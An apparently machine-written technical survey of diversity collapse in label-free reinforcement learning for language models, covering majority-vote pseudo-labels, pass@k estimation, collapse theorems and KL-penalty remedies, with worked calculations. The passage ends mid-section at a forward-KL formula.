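# Keeping answer diversity in reinforcement learning without labels

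## Pass@1, pass@k and training without answer labels

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason, using problems that come without answers. The model writes many solutions to each problem, a simple rule scores them against one another (usually by looking for the most common final answer), and training makes the high-scoring solutions more likely. This often makes the model much more accurate on mathematics problems. A recurring problem is that, although the trained model is right more often on a single attempt, sixteen attempts from it can contain a correct answer for fewer problems than sixteen attempts from the original model. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse" and have proposed many remedies since 2025.

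### Rollouts, rewards and the GRPO advantage

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so two responses to the same question usually differ. A complete response is called a rollout. For a maths problem, it contains some reasoning and a final answer.

The labelled version of the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which a program compares the model's final answer with the known correct one and returns a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model to raise the average reward. For programming tasks, unit tests replace the answer key. The base model is the model before this training begins,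 even if it has already been fine-tuned in other ways.

Turning rewards into updates takes one more step, and the usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of rollouts and measures each reward against the rest of the group. Write $\bar{r}$ for the group's mean reward and $s$ for the standard deviation of its rewards. Rollout i, with reward $r_i$, then gets the advantage

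$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. It subtracts a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training.

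Suppose one rollout out of ten is correct. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +3 and each wrong one gets about −0.33. If nine out of ten are correct, each correct rollout gets about +0.33 and the wrong one gets −3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours problems where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If all ten rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

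### Taking away the answer key

The rewards in the formula need not come from an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the key with a vote. Their method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), samples 64 rollouts per problem, extracts the final answers and uses the most frequent one as a pseudo-label, an unchecked answer that training treats as correct. A rollout earns 1 if it agrees with the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then runs as before, on 32 of the 64 rollouts. As Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, this is strictly a plurality rule, because the winning answer needs only to be the most common one. Nearly everyone in the field still calls it "majority" voting.

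Zhao and colleagues use the model's confidence instead of votes. Their method, INTUITOR, measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary at each token. It averages this distance over the response and uses the result, called self-certainty, in place of the reward in the GRPO formula. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes certainty-based rewards, which are computed from the model's token probabilities, from ensemble-based rewards, which are computed from agreement among rollouts.

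Both kinds can work well when judged by pass@1. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on the questions of the AIME 2024 competition without their answers, and its accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods more directly by training a 3-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset and testing it on 500 other MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty, and to 63.6% with either the vote or the true answers.

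The majority vote disagrees with the answer key on problems where the most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits these errors into two sources. The first is chance variation in a small sample, which more rollouts would fix. The second is that the model's most probable answer is itself wrong, in which case more rollouts make the vote more likely to pick that answer. Wang and colleagues say that this second error cannot, in general, be identified without outside supervision.

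### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled response is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, also averaged over problems. If a single response solves a problem with probability p, all k responses fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex programming model, gave what is now the standard estimator. Draw n rollouts with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

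$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging. The denominator counts the ways of picking k rollouts out of the n, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only wrong ones. Their ratio is the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct answer. Since any such handful is itself a fair set of k attempts, the estimate is right on average. The tempting shortcut, putting the observed rate c/n into $1-(1-p)^k$, comes out too low on average for k above 1. With two correct rollouts out of 32 and k = 16, the estimator gives 0.76 and the shortcut 0.64. (Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem; 32 is common in label-free work, often on a few dozen problems, so the figures there are noisier.)

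Models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose the average success rate on two problems is 0.20. If the rate is 0.20 on both, pass@16 is 0.97. If it is 0.40 on one and zero on the other, pass@16 is 0.50. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which pass@k for a given pass@1 falls as success rates vary more from problem to problem.

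### Why it matters that a correct answer turns up at all

Pass@1 matters to a user who reads one answer and acts on it, while pass@k matters when a later step can pick out the right answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Codex on their set of 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one sample per problem, and 77.5% with 100 samples per problem and unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it solved only 44.5%. Pass@k is therefore a ceiling for any search procedure that generates candidates and then filters them, because a filter cannot select an answer that the model never sampled. Only a perfect checker reaches that ceiling.

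Later training also depends on pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that when no rollout solves a hard problem, RLVR has no successful reasoning to reinforce. Dang and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point with small Gemma and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning worked better from an early fine-tuning checkpoint, chosen for its peak pass@4, than from the final checkpoint, which had higher pass@1. It worked best from an average of early and late weights, which did well on both measures. The early checkpoint's result is stronger evidence for the role of pass@k than the averaged model's, because a higher starting pass@1 cannot explain it.

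Diversity also matters in training without labels because the next pseudo-label comes from the rollouts. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "loss of corrective alternatives", in which a wrong consensus becomes harder to overturn as correct minority answers become rarer in the samples.

### A worked example

Suppose a test consists of two problems. On Problem A, the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, more often than any other answer. On Problem B, it gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Majority-vote training then runs until the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start on each problem. This is complete sharpening, where sharpening means moving probability towards the answers the model already gives most often.

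| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pass@16 before training | 0.997 | 0.815 | 0.91 |
| Pass@1 after complete sharpening | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pass@16 after complete sharpening | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Pass@1 has more than doubled and pass@16 has fallen by almost half. With three attempts the sharpened model is still slightly ahead (0.50 against 0.46), but with four or more the original model scores higher.

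On Problem B, rewarding agreement with the vote makes GRPO penalize the correct answer. In a typical group of ten rollouts, five give the popular wrong answer, one is correct and four make other mistakes. With an answer key, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +3. With the vote, the five rollouts with the popular wrong answer get +1 each, and the correct one gets −1, the same as the four with other mistakes. On Problem A, the vote and the key agree, but training there adds very little to pass@16 because, at a 30% success rate, at least one of sixteen attempts nearly always succeeded already. At the starting rates, a small increase in the success probability adds the same amount to pass@1 on either problem, but about 43 times as much to pass@16 on B as on A.

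Complete sharpening occurs in practice. Zhou et al. used TTRL to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the thirty AIME 2024 problems and tested it on the same problems. Before training, its pass@1 was 10.0% and its pass@16 was 32.4%. Afterwards, both were 16.7%. They can be equal only if the sampled answers to each problem are all right or all wrong, so the trained model got five problems right every time and the other twenty-five wrong every time. He et al. prove that a model ends up in this state if the majority answer stays the same and each update increases its share.

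The example makes an important simplification by treating the problems as separate. Real problems share one set of model weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL can beat the majority-vote accuracy of the model it started from, which could not happen if training only made the model always give its initial majority answer to each problem.

The decline has causes other than wrong pseudo-labels. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in models trained with true labels. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed one RLVR run from its fifth pass through the training data to its twentieth. Pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%,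 while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also caution against reading too much into such a drop, because in their run some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number of others were lost. A label-free method therefore needs to be compared with both the base model and a run with true labels.

### Anchors and the families of remedy

An anchor is anything that ties training to something other than the model's current preferences, such as the base model or true labels. Anchors differ in what they could do for Problem B. A tie to the base model can keep the correct answer at 10%, where a search would still find it, but gives it no help in overtaking the wrong answer at 50%. A true label can do both. The main families of remedy are these:

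- Some methods keep the trained model near the base model, with a KL penalty, a short run or an average of old and new weights, and the base model is their anchor.
- Novelty rewards, as in the EVOL-RL method of Zhou and colleagues, give extra credit to reasoning that differs from the other rollouts, which anchors training to a fixed measure of difference between texts.
- Entropy methods reward policy entropy (the average uncertainty of the next-token distribution) or use it to decide where to branch into new attempts, and their anchor is a standing preference for spread, whichever answers benefit.
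- A small labelled set anchors training to true answers, and *TraPO* (2025) extends its reach by keeping the unlabelled problems whose success rates develop over training as those of the labelled ones do.
- Other methods take the pseudo-label from a rephrased question or, as in *Co-RL* (2026), from a peer model, so that the anchor is a second opinion, useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first.
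- Softer voting gives partial credit outside the majority, and selective voting, as in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), endorses an answer only when the consensus is strong; both still draw on the model's own answers and have no outside anchor.

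## Majority voting with no safeguard: how the range of answers narrows

TTRL (Zuo et al.) rewards agreement with the most common answer. Its only safeguard is a small KL penalty, which some implementations include, so it serves as the baseline for every remedy. A remedy that keeps pass@16 at 30% has helped only if pass@16 would have fallen under plain majority voting.

### One update on one problem

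He and colleagues start with a single problem. Write π(y) for the probability that the current model produces response y, and let the reward r(y) be 1 if y ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The goal of one update is the distribution π′ that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π′ from π. Setting the derivative with respect to each π′(y) to zero, with a constant μ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

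$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to 1. So the update multiplies every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and then rescales everything. If the majority answer had total probability p before, it now has

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

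In other words, the odds p/(1−p) grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

In Problem B from the worked example, the model gives one wrong answer half the time and the correct answer 10% of the time. The table shows three such updates with β = 1, which is far larger than the values people use in training but makes the steps visible.

| Updates | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer | Other mistakes | Pass@16 |
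|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.4% | 21.5% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 0.14 |

If the majority answer is wrong, the correct answer's share shrinks by the same factor as the shares of the other wrong answers. Real training is slower because one gradient step moves the model only part of the way towards π′, so He and colleagues assume that the new share of the majority answer lies between p and p′.

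### Where repeated updates lead

Their Theorem 1, the convergence result mentioned earlier, assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability p increases at every step. It concludes that p converges to 1, that the gap 1 − p shrinks geometrically at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step, and that the model approaches the limit policy

$$\pi_\infty(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/p_0 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the initial majority answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

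Here π₀ is the base model and p₀ is the probability it gave to the majority answer. Every other answer disappears, while the routes to the majority answer keep their original proportions. If the base model reached that answer by algebra twice as often as by geometry, so does the final model. Because only one answer remains, pass@k on the problem is the same for every k.

The two assumptions are too weak for this conclusion. A share that goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, with each increase half the size of the last, rises at every step and never gets past 0.7. The proof uses a stronger assumption than the theorem states, namely that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance from p to p′. With that assumption p does converge to 1. If each update covers exactly the fraction η, then once the gap is small, each step multiplies it by about

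$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

This equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when η = 1, meaning that every gradient step goes all the way to the optimum. Even then it holds only in the limit. In the table above, the gap goes from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, and the successive ratios of 0.54, 0.44 and 0.40 are still falling toward $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. For small β the exponential term vanishes, and the speed depends almost entirely on η. An update that goes 1% of the way removes about 1% of the gap. Convergence is therefore still geometric, but not at the claimed rate in ordinary training.

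The derivation also measures the KL penalty from the current model at each step, whereas GRPO usually measures it from the starting model. With a fixed starting model, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, so that answer's probability stays below 1. At β = 0.001, the value Zhou and colleagues use, the factor is $e^{1000}$, so the distinction makes no practical difference.

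The preserved proportions are more doubtful, because they depend on each update rescaling the probabilities of all majority responses by the same factor, as the exact optimum does. An ordinary policy-gradient step may not do this. In the simplest case, where every response has its own adjustable score, the expected step raises a majority response's score in proportion to how often the model already samples it. Common ways of reaching the majority answer then become even more common relative to rare ones, so training probably preserves less variety of reasoning than the limit policy suggests.

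Tests by He and colleagues do support the convergence itself. They trained on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the rollouts rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. In a separate test, they trained on 25 problems individually with a confidence reward instead of a vote. The model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token, went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start.

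### TTRL against its own starting model

Benchmarks are a more practical test than the controlled setting of single problems. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on three sets of unlabelled problems: the MATH training set, the 500-problem MATH-500 set, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 as percentages, from 32 rollouts per problem.

| Test | Base model | TTRL on the MATH training set | TTRL on MATH-500 | TTRL on AIME 2024 |
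|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 43.6 / 65.8 |
| GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 36.2 / 75.9 | 35.1 / 73.5 |

Pass@1 rises in thirteen of fifteen comparisons with the base model, while pass@16 falls in fourteen and ties in one. Training on the MATH set raises pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 2.1 points and lowers pass@16 by 9.2 points. Training on AIME 2024 itself produces the complete sharpening described earlier. It also lowers pass@16 on AIME 2025, which the model was not trained on, from 30.0% to 18.5%.

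Some of these differences deserve little weight. Each AIME 2025 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller changes on that test could easily be noise. GPQA is a science test with four options per question, so sixteen random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. A lower pass@16 there may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter version are also less uniform. Training on AIME 2024 again ended in complete sharpening, with both measures at 20.0%, whereas pass@16 had been 39.4% before training. But after training on MATH-500, pass@16 rose on four of the five tests, including AIME 2025 (from 30.8% to 34.3%), and fell only on GPQA. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on AIME 2024 for just 30 steps improved its pass@16 on that test from 80.8% to 86.2%. So pass@16 often falls under TTRL, but not always, at least in runs of this length.

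Zhou and colleagues also looked at problems like Problem B. In the 4-billion-parameter model's run on MATH-500, they measured the share of problems with a wrong majority that also had a correct minority, meaning at least one correct rollout. That share fell from 45.1% at step 40 to 38.3% at step 105, while pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 75.4% to 77.8%. From step 0 to step 180, the share fell from 46.6% to 34.4%.

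This is good evidence that wrong majorities become harder to overturn, though part of the fall may come from a change in which problems are counted. A problem leaves the group when training turns its wrong majority into a right one, and this is most likely for problems that already had a strong correct minority. The accuracy of the vote on AIME 2025 is also consistent with wrong majorities becoming harder to overturn, since it improved early in all three TTRL runs and then largely levelled off.

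### When training continues

In most of these runs, pass@1 kept its gains. Using a smaller model and many more problems, He and colleagues found that pass@1 eventually falls as well. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, with 64 problems per step, 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat a run trained with true labels. Its accuracy then declined while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

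They next varied the settings one at a time to see whether the decline was an accident of tuning:

- With 32 rollouts per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With 8 or fewer it lasted the full pass through the data, about 270 steps. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but He and colleagues argue that they also strengthen the push towards whichever answer wins.
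- Splitting each batch of 64 problems into updates of one problem caused collapse within 20 steps. A single update per batch was the most stable choice. With many small updates, the later ones rely on votes cast by a model that has since changed.
- Low sampling temperatures (0.6 and 0.8), which concentrate the rollouts on likely tokens, made the accuracy of the pseudo-labels unstable. A temperature of 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak, and 1.0 worked best overall.

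Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that tuning can delay collapse but not prevent it. That is a reasonable conclusion from the runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the starting model makes a large difference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, showed no collapse by the end of its run. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such fine-tuning, collapsed by step 40.

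Replacing the vote with a confidence measure does not prevent the decline, and how a model fails depends on how its reward is calculated. He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and data. The model declined most slowly under majority voting and self-certainty (the reward in INTUITOR). A third reward, the probability of the whole response, led to very short answers because it multiplies together token probabilities below 1, so every extra token lowers it. For example, 100 tokens at 99% each give 0.37, and 200 give 0.13.

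The remaining two rewards average the model's certainty over the tokens, one using the entropy of each next-token distribution and the other the log-probability of each sampled token. Both led to repetitive text, since padding a response with predictable words raises its average certainty. He and colleagues suggest averaging log-probabilities to correct the bias towards short answers, but that average is one of the two rewards that produced the repetition.

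Theorem 1 does not account for these later collapses, because in it a problem whose initial majority is right ends up right every time. He et al. track "reward accuracy", the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward equals the reward an answer key would give. A problem with a right majority scores 100%. If majorities never changed, reward accuracy could not fall below the share of problems whose initial majority was right. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell to nearly zero by step 200. Unless almost every initial vote was wrong, many right majorities must have turned wrong.

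In a deliberately extreme test that supports the same conclusion, He and colleagues sampled rollouts once for 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from those initial votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that the optimum in their derivation is reachable. It does confirm that, but sharpening each problem separately does not explain why accuracy fell to zero on other problems.

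### Problems that share weights

The model uses the same weights for every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes the effects this sharing can have, and cites a 2025 paper by Shafayat and colleagues for early evidence of the extreme case, in which a model gives the same answer to every problem. A model that answered 0 to everything would earn the full majority-vote reward, because its rollouts would always agree. It would also keep answering 0, because GRPO's advantages are all zero when every rollout gets the same reward.

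Ding's model is simple enough to solve. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the model gives + with probability p. Three rollouts vote. With a basic policy-gradient update, the average push on the log-odds of + is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at p = 0.5. Otherwise it favours the more likely answer, and it weakens as the model becomes certain. It is strongest when the more likely answer has a probability of about 79%.

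Now suppose N problems share a parameter v. The log-odds on problem i are $u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ is specific to that problem and λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. In a language model, v could represent a formatting habit or a bias towards a particular number.

Suppose half the problems have p = 0.60 and the other half have p = 0.40. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so their effects on v cancel. If a small random shift in v then moves the two groups to about 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become roughly +0.068 and −0.024. The net effect on v is now positive, so the shift grows. If the favoured answers had started above 79%, the push would weaken as confidence rose, and the shift would die away.

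Undecided problems therefore amplify a shared bias, but only until each has settled on its own answer. Dataset size matters because it decides how long that takes. Each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, so with more problems each one settles more slowly. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them and moves at a speed that doesn't depend on N. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

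$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, $F_0$ is the push at the model's starting confidence and $F_{\max}$ is the strongest push. A more confident starting model has an $F_0$ closer to $F_{\max}$, which shrinks the logarithm in the denominator and raises the critical number.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, raising the starting preference from about 54% to 75% raised the critical number from 189 problems to 8,740. Models that started above 79% never collapsed. Batch size mattered much less, since increasing it from 8 to 128 problems only about doubled the critical number. In all these simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of the problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%, as Theorem 1 would suggest. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while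 the majority-vote reward approached 1.

The theory offers an explanation for two of He and colleagues' findings: runs on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable while larger ones collapsed, and base models with high initial entropy collapsed sooner. "Stable" here means that accuracy and the reward don't diverge, which can be true even of a fully sharpened model. A small problem set or a confident base model doesn't protect pass@k, because the model still sharpens towards its favoured answer on each problem. This is why Zhou and colleagues' thirty-problem run could raise pass@1 on its training set and still produce the worst losses of pass@16 on AIME 2024 and 2025.

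Sharing weights can also help. He and colleagues trained separately on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Ding's theory allows for this with a second kind of coupling, in which sharpening the model's answers to one problem also sharpens its answers to others, each towards the answer the model prefers for that problem. If this coupling is strong enough relative to the shared bias, adding problems no longer causes collapse.

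It is unclear how far the theory applies to language models. Ding tested it on a small Transformer that compares the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. Redesigning the output to remove the shared bias prevented collapse in every run, and adding the bias back made collapse return, which is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism. The theory's numerical predictions were less successful. A network that the theory predicted would be safe, given its initial confidence, collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, and the best predictor matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. This is partly because the coupling between problems changes as the network learns. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the critical number for a model like Qwen3-1.7B-Base has not been measured.

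## Staying close to the base model: KL penalties, short runs and weight averaging

The most direct way to counter the loss of answer diversity under majority voting is to limit how far the model moves from its starting distribution. A KL penalty limits this movement during training, a short run or a small problem set limits the amount of training, and weight averaging moves the model part of the way back afterwards. None of these methods needs labels, and all are easy to add to TTRL.

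### What a fixed reference guarantees

The collapse theorem measures the KL penalty from the current model, so the reference moves with every update. Suppose instead that the reference stays at the base model π₀. For one problem, training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_0\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0$$

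where p₀ is the majority answer's share under the base model. This looks almost identical to the earlier formula, but π* is now a resting point, and further training on the same majority answer doesn't move it. Since Z is never larger than $e^{1/\beta}$, every response keeps at least a fraction $e^{-1/\beta}$ of its original probability.

A KL penalty toward a moving reference doesn't keep the probability of minority answers above a fixed minimum. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the penalty effectively weakens as training continues. After n updates, the policy is the same as it would be with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/n.

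The floor depends heavily on β. The table applies the formula to Problem B from the worked example, where the wrong majority answer starts at 50% and the correct answer at 10%. The last column averages pass@1 over Problems A and B.

| β | Correct answer on B | Pass@16 on B | Pass@256 on B | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
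| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.320 | 0.998 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 0.021 | 0.290 | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.2, the model can still produce the correct answer, but the chance of sampling it at least once is about 2% in 16 attempts and 29% in 256. At β = 0.005, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, so the floor is practically zero.

The penalty also limits the gain in pass@1. Keeping pass@16 on Problem B at 0.5 takes a β of about 0.76, and average pass@1 then rises only to 0.33 instead of 0.50. In this example, a KL penalty lets the trainer choose a point between the base model and the sharpened one, but keeping a little over half of the pass@16 on B means losing more than half of the gain in pass@1.

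In GRPO the floor is probably lower than the table suggests. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes advantages. For rewards of 0 and 1 this is at most 0.5, so the gap between a majority answer and any other is at least 2 rather than 1. In a group of eight where only one answer differs from the majority, the gap is about 3. A larger gap has the same effect as a smaller β.

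A fixed reference can help preserve some of the variety of reasoning behind an answer. Dang and colleagues analyze a simplified problem with several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that without a KL penalty, both GRPO and the older REINFORCE algorithm end up choosing a single good option, because whichever one gets ahead by chance is sampled more often and so gains more reward. With a KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy, REINFORCE keeps the good options in their initial proportions.

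Their argument uses true rewards, but it should also apply to voting as long as the majority answer stays the same. The "good" options would then be the different routes to that answer. This would make the preserved proportions in the collapse theorem's limit policy more credible for a fixed reference than for a moving one. Even with the penalty, though, the final policy is never more diverse than the initial one.

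### Tests of a very small penalty

He et al. tested the KL penalty in label-free training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with β = 0.005. With majority voting, the penalty brought small early gains, made training more variable and delayed collapse by about 40 steps. It also made little difference with four confidence rewards, where only the self-certainty run avoided collapse.

They call the penalty's anchor "the reference policy" but don't say outright that it is the frozen base model. Using the frozen base model is usual in GRPO and fits their separate measurements of drift from "the reference model". If the reference had been updated during training, the penalty would have been even weaker.

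They attribute the disappointing result to the penalty being fixed while the reward changes with the model. The reward sharpens the model, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference, and training oscillates between the two. In their view, regularization designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilize such training.

The calculation above suggests a simpler explanation, that β was far too small. Moving all the probability to an answer that starts at 50% gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At β = 0.005, this subtracts about 0.0035 from the objective, while the average reward rises by 0.5. The penalty would equal the largest possible reward only at a divergence of 200 nats. It might therefore restrain a model drifting into text the base model would almost never generate, which could explain the 40-step delay. But it has almost no effect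 on ordinary sharpening.

The two explanations are compatible, and a changing reward may well account for the extra variance. But it does not remove the floor, because the bound of $e^{-1/\beta}$ holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the optimum always gives the correct answer on Problem B a probability of at least 3.7%, whichever answer the current vote favours. Distinguishing the explanations would require a test with a much larger β than the 0 and 0.005 for which He and colleagues report results. Pass@k should improve as β rises if the small coefficient is the cause, but not if the changing reward is.

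The self-certainty exception is also weak evidence for the penalty. In their experiments, self-certainty held up through a full pass over the data without any KL term, and it was unusually insensitive to batch size and the number of rollouts. But *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) used the same KL coefficient of 0.005, explicitly against a frozen reference, and self-certainty failed badly on three Qwen2.5 models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average response shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, eventually fell to zero.

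Accuracy declined more slowly on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model He and colleagues used. After 200 steps, the model still had about 81% of its peak accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. The base model may explain this exception better than the penalty does.

A softer form of voting did no better under the same penalty. Joarder and colleagues rewarded each rollout in proportion to the share of rollouts that agreed with it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. Some evidence for the penalty comes from another model family. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a study of which problems to label, reports occasional instability on Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model without the KL penalty.

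### Penalizing selected tokens

Joarder and colleagues also tried KL-Cov, a more targeted penalty from earlier work on labelled training. For each token, it subtracts the batch averages from the token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplies the two differences. A large positive product often means that training is making an already likely token more likely. KL-Cov selects the 2% of tokens with the largest products and penalizes changes in their probability relative to the model that generated the rollouts.

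They combined KL-Cov with a reward made up of answer agreement and self-certainty. Without KL-Cov, the combined reward delayed collapse to between steps 240 and 260. With it, accuracy was still stable at step 280 for all three coefficients they tried, from 0.0005 to 0.1. At step 340, their longer run on Qwen2.5-1.5B had 88.9% of its peak GSM8K accuracy.

These results are encouraging for durability, although each comes from a single run. Why the method works is less clear. Changing the penalty coefficient 200-fold hardly affected the outcome, which would be odd if the penalty were responsible. KL-Cov also removes GRPO's usual limit on update size for the selected tokens, and the sweep had no run that removed this limit with the coefficient set to zero, which would have helped separate the two effects.

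The results also provide little evidence about pass@k, since the main comparisons use greedy pass@1. KL-Cov's reference is the model that produced the latest rollouts, so the penalty can slow each step but sets no lasting lower limit on the probability of correct answers that only a minority of samples reach. In a run of fixed length, slowing the steps may be enough to preserve those answers.

### Which way to measure the distance

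KL divergence is not symmetric, and the usual direction is poorly suited to protecting pass@k. Suppose training reduces the probability of the correct answer to Problem B to zero and rescales the probabilities of the other answers. Pass@16 on that problem falls from 0.815 to zero, but the divergence is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. The standard penalty averages over responses from the trained model, so answers the model no longer gives contribute nothing to it.

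Forward KL averages over the base model's responses instead:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

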